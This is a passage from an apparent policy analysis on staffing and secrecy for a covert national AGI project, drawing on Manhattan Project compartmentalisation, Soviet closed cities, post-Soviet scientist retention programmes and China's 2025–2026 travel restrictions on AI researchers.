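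If 510 in every 1,000 researchers are citizens, recruiters for the illustrative 1,000-person project would need a pool of about 880 to find its 450 researchers and engineers, even if every citizen accepted and passed the investigation. Many wouldn't pass quickly, because investigators spend longest on foreign ties such as a naturalised researcher's parents in Shanghai.

### Why the same rule costs China less

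A Chinese project could admit only Chinese nationals and lose few researchers. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, held a degree from outside China. Degrees don't prove nationality, but DeepSeek probably employs very few foreigners. If foreigners made up, for illustration, 2% of a team of 1,000, excluding them would leave 980 people.

Chinese officials would lose far more people if they excluded researchers with foreign experience as well as foreign citizens. In the Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek, just over half of the authors had only Chinese affiliations. Excluding everyone else would cut a similar team of 1,000 to about 535, close to the American figure. At DeepSeek, it would remove most of the stable core.

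### What exclusion cost in the Second World War

Britain's nationality rules accidentally helped start its atomic bomb project. Otto Frisch, from Vienna, and Rudolf Peierls, from Berlin, were refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, where the physics department was developing a secret component for radar. The rules on aliens kept both men out of that work. Mark Oliphant, who ran the department, sometimes asked Peierls for help with the mathematics while pretending the problem was purely academic.

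In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a memorandum arguing that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The real amount was many times larger, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon. The British government set up a committee to study the idea and at first excluded both men because of their origins. Peierls protested, and they joined a technical subcommittee. The main committee's 1941 report helped to persuade the United States to build the bomb.

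Britain was lucky that Frisch and Peierls stayed and took their idea to its government. If a project turns away an AI researcher today, that researcher can take the next idea to a competitor.

A strict nationality rule would have excluded some of the Manhattan Project's leaders. In August 1940, American army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi or Leo Szilard on secret work, and wrongly described Szilard, a Hungarian Jewish refugee, as pro-German. The government employed them anyway. Fermi, an Italian, was an enemy alien until October 1942. Two months later, the reactor he had designed in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was born in Germany and became an American citizen only in 1941. Britain sent a mission of about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos from late 1943, and Otto Frisch hurriedly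 became a British citizen to join it.

The Manhattan Project relaxed its vetting for some important scientists, although AI Frontiers claims that the FBI rigorously checked every one of the project's nearly 129,000 people. Security officers distrusted Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and friends had belonged to the Communist Party, and he had been running Los Alamos for months without full clearance. In July 1943 General Groves ordered them to clear him "irrespective of the information" they held, because the project could not do without him. Groves also relied on British assurances about the members of the British mission, one of whom, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. But a citizens-only rule would not have stopped Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos and were born in New York.

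### The argument over an American AGI project

Some Americans want their government to run or closely supervise a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They disagree about whether foreigners could work on it.

The main argument for keeping many of them out is the risk of espionage. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory. Former intelligence officers told them that Chinese officials put pressure on researchers through relatives at home, starting with the relatives' medical care or careers and going as far as imprisonment. Researchers also said that a ten-minute conversation between experts could give away an idea that makes training ten times more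 efficient. If so, securing the model's weights isn't enough. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials whose job was to look for spies, so it may overstate how common spying is. But there are also public cases. Mint's *AI national security threat* recounts that in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

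Others want a nationality ban. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a letter calling for an end to Chinese scientists' work at American national laboratories, which had given access to as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals in recent years. The letter argued that vetting could not reliably uncover ties to the Chinese Communist Party and that the number of applicants could overwhelm vetting staff.

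Just Security argues instead that a ban would drive away the people who give the United States its lead. Its recent example was a Commerce Department rule of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees too. The department lifted the rule on 30 June. Suspicion can also lead staff to leave a company without any ban. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a security threat.

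Just Security proposes stricter checks for people with more access, rather than a ban. Most employees would go through simple screening. People who query unreleased models would face a review of their foreign travel, business ties and official contacts, and the few who could copy a model's weights would undergo something close to a government clearance investigation. Harris and Harris take a similar position. They want harsher checks, including searches of phones and laptops, but would also expand the Limited Access Authorization because so many of the best researchers come from abroad.

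The espionage argument is strong, but it only weakly supports a citizens-only rule. Harris and Harris themselves say that China also puts pressure on American citizens with family there. Such a rule would admit a naturalised citizen whose parents live in Beijing and reject a Canadian with no ties to China. Investigating each person's contacts is slower but deals with the actual risk.

Graded checks are better suited to a company protecting its weights and algorithms than to a covert project, because even a junior employee could reveal that a covert project exists. A government breaking an agreement would also need to hide the project from the governments of some of its foreign employees, so it would have a stronger reason than any company to hire only citizens. In the United States, this would exclude perhaps half of the researchers it wanted.

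## Dividing knowledge among the staff

Some recruits may talk even if a project vets them carefully. Compartmentalisation, or dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their own task requires, limits what each of them could reveal. It suits routine jobs such as cleaning data or replacing broken chips much better than it suits research, and even the Manhattan Project exempted the scientists who designed the bomb.

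Dividing the work leaves fewer people able to expose the whole project and gives everyone else less to reveal. Suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 people in the illustrative project know its purpose. At the invented rate of exposure used earlier, the chance that somebody reveals the purpose within a year would fall from 63% to about 18%. The other 800 could reveal only fragments, though an intelligence service that heard from several of them could piece them together.

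### Groves's rule

General Groves wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the army put this into practice. Under its regulations, managers had to organise employees into small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss the others' work. Managers split up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody saw much of the whole. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for.

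Written agreements controlled what information the sites could exchange. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would share only information that helped the work at both, and listed the people who could take part. For the most sensitive subjects, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to go to Chicago. Anyone who needed information that an agreement didn't cover had to ask Groves or the district engineer, the officer who ran the project day to day.

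Holding high office did not entitle anyone to information about the Manhattan Project. Groves withheld it even from members of Congress until the project needed at least $600 million for a single year. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who got the money approved without telling most of their colleagues about the project.

### The Oak Ridge operators

About 10,000 young women operated the calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. A calutron used magnets to separate uranium-235, which the bomb needed, from the more common uranium-238. Each operator watched a panel and adjusted its knobs to maximize output. The Y-12 National Security Complex, as the plant is now called, notes that only people with doctorates could run the cyclotrons at Berkeley. Many of the Oak Ridge operators had just left high school.

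Accounts differ on what the operators were told about their work. The Park Service says they were given no clue, while the Department of Energy says they were told only that it was vital to the war. *Y-12* says they believed they were making some kind of catalyst, which fits the National Counterintelligence Center's statement that officials invented a plausible but false explanation for workers at this plant. Supervisors may have told different people different things.

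The secret held until the end of the war. Blue Ridge Country's *Girl Power, Circa 1940* recounts that Ruth Huddleston, a 19-year-old operator, learned what she had been doing when her supervisor announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima. Another operator, Gladys Owens, returned in 2004 and asked Ray Smith, the plant's historian, to show her what her job had been. She remembered bobby pins flying out of her hair, which was a good clue to the powerful magnets but not to what they were for.

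The Department of Energy also describes a contest in which the operators outperformed a group of scientists. The scientists kept adjusting the dials and looking for the causes of faults, while the women called a supervisor when something went wrong. If the story is accurate, it helps explain why the job was so easy to separate from the rest of the work. An operator could do it very well without understanding the machine, as long as she could report a fault to someone who did.

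Fear also helped to keep the secret. Some operators noticed that colleagues who asked too many questions soon lost their jobs, according to Oak Ridge Today (2018). Dismissing such people would be risky for a covert AI project, because they would be the ones who had begun to guess its purpose.

### The Los Alamos colloquium

Groves wanted the same divisions inside Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer thought the scientists had to talk to one another. In May 1943 he started a weekly colloquium where staff discussed technical problems from across the laboratory. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* says that Hans Bethe had suggested it and that Edward Teller was put in charge. Groves called the colloquium a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people would guard the secrets better if they understood why secrecy mattered.

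Groves and Oppenheimer compromised on the Los Alamos meetings. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, scientists could attend but technicians couldn't. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed that information. Ben Diven, who attended, recalled in an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that the audience numbered some hundreds and that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed. Either the scientists ignored Groves's limits or Diven was thinking only of the laboratory's own work.

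Oppenheimer's rules for documents were also looser than Groves's. Staff could read whatever would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular pieces of information, and division leaders could recommend a person for general access. The library kept a list of who could see what. Coloured badges still kept clerks, builders and junior technical workers out of some areas, and a few test sites admitted only people whose names and badge numbers were on a list.

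This openness probably made the laboratory's spies more useful to Moscow. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall were scientists, so Groves's compromise allowed them this openness. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that Soviet spying yielded more useful information at Los Alamos than at Berkeley or Chicago. But Los Alamos also had the most valuable secrets, and Fuchs and Hall, who worked on the bomb itself, would have known a great deal under any rules.

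### What ignorance cost

Los Alamos lost its deputy director within weeks because of compartmentalisation. Edward Condon, a physicist who had helped to run research at Westinghouse, resigned on 26 April 1943. He told Oppenheimer that the policy depressed him and meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Seidel writes that Oppenheimer never managed to replace him. Condon had accepted the job before he learned how little he could discuss with the other sites, and by the time he left he knew the purpose of Los Alamos.

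Other scientists complained about lost time. Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier, because people in separate compartments each had half the information they needed to see that enough uranium-235 could be produced. He had opposed the policy throughout, and his estimate can't be tested. James Franck, a physicist in Chicago, conceded that the army had to be strict but said it had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time. Groves, by contrast, believed the policy made people more efficient by stopping them from satisfying their curiosity to the project's detriment.

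Secrecy also got in the way of simple jobs. When Los Alamos ordered punched-card calculating machines from IBM, it couldn't tell the company where they were going, so IBM couldn't send anyone to assemble them. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, says IBM named its best maintenance man, who had been drafted, and the army posted him to Los Alamos. He arrived three days after the machines, by which time Feynman and two other physicists had started putting them together.

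Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Feynman recalled that the Oak Ridge staff kept getting their uranium measurements wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material in the same way. They saw no reason not to. The army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller quantities were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons can start a chain reaction in far less uranium, releasing enough radiation to kill people nearby.

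The danger at Oak Ridge had gone unnoticed because the people who understood neutrons didn't know how the plant stored its uranium. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the danger. An officer asked him to give the plant's staff safety rules without the physics, and he refused because he thought people could not follow such rules without understanding them. The colonel in charge thought about it for five minutes, then let him tell them everything. The engineers learned to do the calculations themselves and redesigned the plant.

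The army could only appeal to most workers' trust, patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. A covert AI project would have to ask for the same trust in peacetime, from recruits who are used to discussing their work with colleagues and could find another job.

### Feynman's computing group

The most famous evidence that secrecy slows people down is Feynman's story of telling the soldiers who ran the IBM machines what their calculations were for. He said they finished three problems in the nine months before he told them and nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in the monthly rate.

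This is one man's recollection, given long after the war, but Archer's history supports part of it. The group had been completing less than one problem a month, and it completed none in March 1945. Between April and July it completed twelve, or three a month, which is the later rate Feynman remembered. Archer thinks the briefing probably took place in April, but he relies on Feynman's account of its effect.

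Other changes happened at about the same time. In January, Feynman had taken over supervision from Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he neglected the group. Faster multiplying machines had been in use since November. The approaching bomb test gave everyone a reason to hurry. Archer attributes much of the improvement to running up to three problems at once, each with cards of a different colour, so that fewer machines sat idle.

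Knowing the purpose may have helped the soldiers to find such improvements, so the coloured cards are at most partial evidence against Feynman's explanation. The briefing probably raised output, but nobody can say by how much. A vaguer sense of purpose was enough for some people. Another member of the computing staff, whose interview the Nuclear Museum published, knew only that the calculations might help to end the war quickly and asked no questions.

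### Access limits at AI companies

AI companies have started to divide knowledge in a similar way, mainly to stop competitors and foreign spies from stealing their methods. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting", under which employees can work only on projects they have permission to see. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff could discuss o1, an early reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the tents separated even senior staff from one another. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and installed biometric locks.

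SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes these details to unnamed people close to the company. They said the effort sped up after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. A hacker had already got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

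Outsiders know less about other companies. Google has said that its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with the second of RAND's five security levels. The first level keeps out hobbyists, and the fifth is meant to withstand the world's best attackers.

A company can restrict access to a model's weights more easily than access to the ideas behind it. Sella Nevo of RAND told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Staff can send questions to a model without being able to copy it. A company could also require two people to approve any copying, as the US National Security Agency did for sensitive data after Edward Snowden leaked its files.

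Ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. It identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas and makes compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting them, but acknowledges that stronger protection has drawbacks for the organisation.

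All these measures hide how a company builds its models, but even OpenAI's receptionists know that OpenAI trains AI. A covert project would have to hide the training itself, or its scale, from some of its own staff, and no AI company is known to have tried this.

### Which AI work can be divided

Some AI jobs resemble the calutron operators' work, because people can do them well and pass any problem to somebody else. Other jobs consist mainly of working out what went wrong. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the tasks described earlier.

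| Task | What the person has to see | How well it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data | Documents and the rules for rejecting them | Well |
| Writing practice problems | Problems, answers and perhaps some of the model's attempts | Well |
| Running the cluster | Chips, power, cooling and faults | Fairly well, though operators can estimate the size of a run |
| Testing one idea in small models | Code and small-scale results | Partly |
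| Splitting a run across thousands of chips | The model's size and structure | Badly |
| Testing the finished model | What it can do | Badly |
| Diagnosing a failing run | Data, code, settings and hardware records together | Hardly at all |

A failing run shows why the last task is so hard to divide. During training, engineers watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. It should fall gradually. A sudden jump might be caused by a corrupt batch of data, a learning rate that is too high, a software error or a single chip that has started making arithmetic errors. Engineers usually go back to a saved copy of the model, change one thing and see whether the jump returns. If it returns without the suspect data, they look at the settings or the chips.

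Somebody has to see all of this evidence at once. If the data team, the model's designers and the cluster's operators can't talk to one another, each can honestly report that nothing looks wrong on their side. A manager could grant special permission to talk, as Groves did, but a two-day delay on a cluster of 5,000 chips would waste 240,000 chip-hours, and a covert project can't easily get more chips.

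Small experiments look easier to separate, since a researcher can test a new method without knowing what the final model is for. But researchers who never see the large run can't learn which of their ideas worked at that scale, so they will improve more slowly and probably lose interest. They may also be harder to recruit, because access to large runs is one of the main things a covert employer can offer.

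A covert project would probably do best to separate one team strictly from everyone else and let its members talk freely among themselves, as at Los Alamos. The data cleaners, problem writers and most of the cluster's operators could work outside that team and be given a false explanation, much as most of Biopreparat's staff were. In the project of 1,000, around 200 people would still be on the inside, including the researchers the project most needs to keep, and each of them would know enough to expose it.

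## Closed cities and travel bans

A state can retain people who know its secrets by settling them in a closed city, where it restricts residence and travel to protect secret work, as the Soviet Union did with its nuclear weapons scientists. It can also impose exit controls, which require people to get official permission before going abroad, as China began to do in 2026 for some AI staff at private companies. Both methods probably reduce departures among the people they cover. But the closed cities kept their residents largely by giving them a better life than they could find elsewhere, and a state would struggle to do that for a leading AI researcher.

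### Arzamas-16

Arzamas-16 was the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos, where scientists designed the country's first atomic and hydrogen bombs. The government founded it in 1946 at Sarov, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, and by 1948 had cut it off from the outside world. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017), barbed wire and guards surrounded such cities, and nobody could enter or leave without authorisation. At Arzamas-16, informers watched the residents, officials erased their identities from the census, and the top scientists had bodyguards day and night. Scientists had to write their reports by hand because the authorities didn't trust typists.

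The name Arzamas-16 was misleading, because Arzamas is a real city some 60 kilometres away and the number looked like that of a post office box. Officials first chose Arzamas-60, then worried that the 60 would give away the distance. As Rindzevičiūtė (2025) explains in *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*, Soviet maps and publications left the place out until 1990. The authorities also classified the history of the monastery, because it would have revealed where the laboratory was. The road sign at the entrance said only "City". In the 1980s two designers born there realised that neither they nor their children knew anything about their home town. The secrecy probably hid the city better from Soviet citizens than from American intelligence, and scientists at the time made fun of it because foreign satellites could see the city anyway.

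The closed cities were modelled on the Gulag, the Soviet system of labour camps. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that they adopted the camps' physical isolation and deliberately obscure language. They also used the camps' prisoners, about 10,000 of whom built the first laboratories and housing at Arzamas-16. To protect the secret, the authorities then forced most of these prisoners to settle in the remote Far East. The builders probably knew much less about the bomb than the scientists did, but were treated far more harshly.

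Scientists' freedom to travel depended on rank. Leading scientists and managers could visit Moscow, where they were given flats and summer houses. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, had his own railway carriage from 1952, which he could attach to any train to reach another nuclear site. Ordinary scientists and engineers had no such privileges. The museum writes that many residents of closed cities never left them, but this can't have been true of everyone below the top. One resident of another closed city remembers a family trip when he was six.

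### What residents received in return

Housing was a strong attraction. During the war Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, had permission to hire as many scientists as he wanted, but Moscow had nowhere for them to live. At Arzamas-16 the leading scientists and administrators had spacious villas among trees and gardens, typically with two families in each. Workers lived in low-rise flats or in houses, including prefabricated ones that Finland and Germany had supplied as war reparations. The city had good schools by the standards of the time, as well as a hospital, a cinema and a house of culture.

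Residents also avoided military service and the shortages that other Soviet citizens faced. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at Arzamas-16, recalled that leading researchers "lived very well", with very large salaries and far easier access to food and goods.

The weapons laboratory, a weapons factory and a construction company together employed the city's population and paid for all its public services. This dependence presumably kept people in the city as firmly as the fence did. Someone who fell out with an employer could lose a job, a home and their children's school places all at once.

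Other closed cities took longer to become comfortable. Chelyabinsk-65, now called Ozersk, made plutonium in the southern Urals. In its early years, alcoholism was common and the city lacked basic infrastructure. Conditions improved only after Stalin's death in 1953, when architects arrived to design new flats, shops and cinemas. At one point its residents owned two to twenty times as many cars and household appliances as the average Soviet citizen.

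The historian Kate Brown argues that this comfort did more for secrecy than the guards did. Her book *Plutopia* compares Ozersk with Richland, the Washington state town that housed workers from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. She wanted to know why two dangerous plants, which together employed hundreds of thousands of people, produced no significant whistleblowers for decades. In a 2013 talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, she said that managers in both countries had learned that the best way to ensure security was to create an affluent community whose members felt they had won a "golden ticket". Stalin told Kurchatov that Russia, though poor, could still let a few people live well.

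The comparison with Richland strongly supports Brown's argument. American workers could resign and move away, yet Richland kept its people and its secrets too. One resident remembered his father saying that, with his skills and education, he could not provide for his family so well anywhere else. But Brown also notes that people in both towns could see how much worse life was nearby. The arrangement depended on that gap, and an AI researcher with offers from several companies might find life better outside the project.

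### Did residents want the fence?

When the government asked the people of Ozersk in 1989 and again in 1999 whether to open the city, they voted to keep it closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would refuse to stay if it opened. One resident said people were proud that the state trusted them enough to let them live there. Another, Konstantin, said that as a child he thought the word "city" meant a protected place. On a family trip at six, he was shocked to see an old woman begging in the street.

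People like Konstantin saw the fence as a way to keep criminals and beggars out. This may explain why the 1999 vote went the same way as the 1989 vote, even though the state had by then stopped looking after the city properly. The votes overstate how attractive a closed city is to outsiders, because only residents voted. Many of them had grown up behind the fence, and anyone who hated the idea had presumably tried to avoid moving there.

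Feelings at Arzamas-16 were more mixed, especially among scientists who could have worked elsewhere. Some of the first generation later admitted that they had never meant to spend their lives there and had hoped to leave after the first bomb was detonated, which happened in 1949. Managers later attracted young scientists by promising them a flat in Moscow and a *propiska*, the permit a Soviet citizen needed to live there. Some prominent scientists left Arzamas-16 to keep their Moscow permits.

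The city still has this problem. Rosatom, the state company that now runs Russia's nuclear industry, accepts that Sarov doesn't appeal to young people from Moscow and recruits from regional universities instead. It does so even though the average salary in Sarov, about $800 a month in 2022, was almost double the average in the surrounding region.

Much of the testimony about life in these cities comes from memoirs and interviews that Rosatom collected. Rindzevičiūtė thinks the contributors or the company most likely censored them. The first Soviet newspaper report on Arzamas-16, in November 1990, was less flattering, describing a zone behind barbed wire watched so closely by the KGB that it "did not need a prison".

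### When the state stopped paying

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed most of what had made the closed cities attractive. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. The soldiers who guarded the cities took pay cuts too, and scientists became free to leave both the city and the country. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, recounts that Vladimir Nechai, who directed Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, killed himself in 1996. His employees had gone unpaid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", and he could do nothing about it.

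Western governments feared that former Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Scientists from the biological weapons programme had an especially hard time. Jonathan Tucker reported in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) that the virus institute Vector had lost an estimated 3,500 people by 1994. Even senior scientists often did not receive their salaries, which averaged $100 a month, and Iran was offering some of them as much as $5,000. Igor Domaradskij, a former Biopreparat scientist, wrote in his memoirs that he was so desperate for work in March 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy, which did not reply.

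Yet the mass departure that officials had predicted never came. Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five of their colleagues had gone to work in Iran, but that most people had turned the Iranians down. A Pentagon adviser estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, mainly to places such as the United States and Europe. That is about 3% of Biopreparat's scientists and engineers, though nobody knew how many had gone to countries that worried the Pentagon. Tucker argues that most scientists stayed because few Russians wanted to leave their families and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for much more money.

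He also warned that scientists could help a foreign weapons programme without leaving Russia. They could advise it by email, sell it documents, or work for it at home under cover of an ordinary business deal. Exit controls would have stopped none of this, and they wouldn't stop an AI researcher from explaining a method over the phone.

### Paying scientists to stay at home

The United States and its allies responded by paying weapons scientists to do peaceful work. A 1991 law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar provided money for dismantling Soviet weapons and for joint projects with the people who had made them. In 1992 governments founded the largest scheme for scientists, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work about two years later.

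By early 1999 the centre had spent nearly $190 million, and 17,800 scientists were receiving its grants of about $400 to $700 a month. That is about $10,700 per scientist, enough for 15 to 27 months of grants if none of it went to equipment or administration. The grants were a small fraction of what Iran was offering, but American officials thought they worked because they let people stay at home. By the time Russia announced in August 2010 that it would withdraw, the centre had funded more than 2,700 projects with over $850 million, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates*.

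A second programme, the US Department of Energy's Nuclear Cities Initiative, began in 1998 to create civilian work in ten of the closed cities. Sarov gained a computing centre, a site for making medical technology, and access to business loans. Hundreds of American and Russian scientists visited each other's laboratories, but Rindzevičiūtė finds the programme's effect on the local economy harder to see. The high security that had helped to keep scientists in Sarov now complicated the programme's logistics, making it harder to create other work for them.

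### Ball and Gerber's survey

The best evidence on whether such payments work comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, used the survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). Half of the scientists had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success, and 38% had never applied.

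The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in December 2004, reports that 21% of the scientists surveyed said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12% among scientists with Western grants and 25% among the others. The sample was split evenly between these two groups, which would give an average of 18.5%, so the summary may be combining answers from slightly different groups. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Having worked on weapons made no difference.

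Scientists who said they would consider a job in these countries would not necessarily take one, and as far as anyone knows, far fewer than a fifth of Russian scientists went. The grants also weren't given at random. The winners may already have had better prospects in Russia, which would have made them less tempted by Iran even without a grant. Ball and Gerber's partial answer is that Russian grants had no such effect. If success in general kept people at home, winners of Russian grants should also have been less willing to leave.

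The survey also missed the people who mattered most, those at Sarov's weapons laboratory and the other nuclear centres under Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, because the ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. The State Department programme that funded the grants also paid for the survey, so it stood to benefit from Ball and Gerber's conclusion that the programme worked and needed more money, though that conclusion may well be right.

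Most of the scientists surveyed approved of controls on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad. Many of them had never worked on weapons, so they may have been thinking mostly of other people. Still, Ball found that most felt a strong responsibility for how others used their research, and a duty to put the national interest above their own. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which draws on the same survey, reports, however, that younger scientists leaned towards more individualistic views. A covert AI project would probably have a young staff, as today's Chinese AI companies do.

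Russia's experience in the 1990s also suggests that a secret project has to keep costing money after it ends, because its former staff retain their knowledge. A state that closes the project or runs short of money must keep paying them or accept the risk that someone else will hire them.

### China's exit controls on AI staff

China now restricts the travel of AI staff who work openly. The reports name two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which sell their services, release models and publish papers with their researchers' names on them. These restrictions are the only known attempt by a state to keep AI researchers from leaving, and a state could apply the same rules to the staff of a covert project.

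China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies, which commonly keep their senior executives' passports. Its travel rules for private AI companies have developed in steps.

| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States | Press report |
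| By May 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus barred from leaving China | Press report |
| May 2026 | Permission needed for foreign travel by selected staff at private AI companies | Unnamed sources |
| 15 September 2026 | New exit and entry rules, including bans for endangering industrial or technological security | Published rules |
| September 2026 | Permission also needed by the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |
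| 16 October 2026 | Draft export controls on AI technology, with registration required at once | Published draft |

The March 2025 advice was not a ban. Chinese officials were worried about leaks, theft of technology and American companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their travel plans, but didn't necessarily have to wait for approval.

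The case of Manus seems to have alarmed Beijing. The company, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), started in China, moved its registration to Singapore, and then agreed to a $2 billion takeover by Meta. Chinese officials barred two of its co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the deal, the Financial Times reported, even though the company was by then registered abroad. The government eventually ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

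In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including founders, researchers and executives, to get permission before travelling abroad (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, carried by The Straits Times). Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country rather than simply by seniority or employer, and it was unclear how many they had chosen. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and the industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its questions.

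New exit and entry rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). These rules cover the whole population. Bloomberg then reported, again from unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Two of those sources said that officials had already notified several people, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Keeping a researcher's family in the country gives the researcher a strong reason to return from a conference abroad.

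October's measure applied to technology rather than people. China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Research already in the public domain would stay exempt. The list was still a draft, but companies had to register such exports from 16 October, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains. Registration covers deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control, so the government would learn early of another sale like that of Manus.

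The account of the permission system is probably accurate in outline, though the system's reach is much less certain. Nearly everything known about it comes from two Bloomberg stories, which other outlets have repeated without adding their own sources. But several people spoke to Bloomberg, the system closely resembles what China already does with nuclear scientists, and the published September rules also support the account.

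### Whether confinement is worth the cost

No published figures show whether fewer AI researchers have left China since the restrictions began. The rules probably have some effect on the people who need permission to leave, but their effect on everyone else is less certain.

Bloomberg raised the possibility that engineers who hope to work abroad will leave before officials add them to the list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may decide not to come home. Suppose a hypothetical country has 1,000 valuable researchers, 50 of whom would normally leave each year, and exit controls cut this to 10. If news of the controls leads another 100 to leave while they can, the country needs two and a half years to make up the loss. The losses come at the start and the benefit builds up slowly, so controls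 make more sense for a state that expects to need its researchers for a decade than for one rushing to finish a model within two years.

A government can reduce early departures by telling researchers about a travel restriction only once it applies to them, as China seems to have done. The most important researchers then have no chance to leave first. Younger researchers who expect to become important can still leave, and the country may not notice the loss for years.

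Travel restrictions could deter Chinese researchers from returning from the United States. Few return, but one who did was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, and losing a handful of people like him could matter more than dozens of ordinary departures. He might have returned even with such restrictions in place, and they do not make American visas easier to get.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes a different forecast from Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between countries because they have the money and contacts, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. China's rules target the people Li expects to stay mobile. If both pressures continue, few people at any level will move easily, and the tacit knowledge researchers carry between laboratories will spread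 more slowly. China would then keep more of its own knowledge but learn less from other countries.

A covert project would care less about that, because it couldn't let its staff mix with foreign colleagues anyway. Exit controls would suit it because they cost little and let people go on living at home, and because in a country that already restricts many AI researchers, one more who can't travel would attract no attention. But they leave staff free to talk to friends, former colleagues and anyone they meet online. Within months, people who knew about China's controls had told a foreign news agency even about those.

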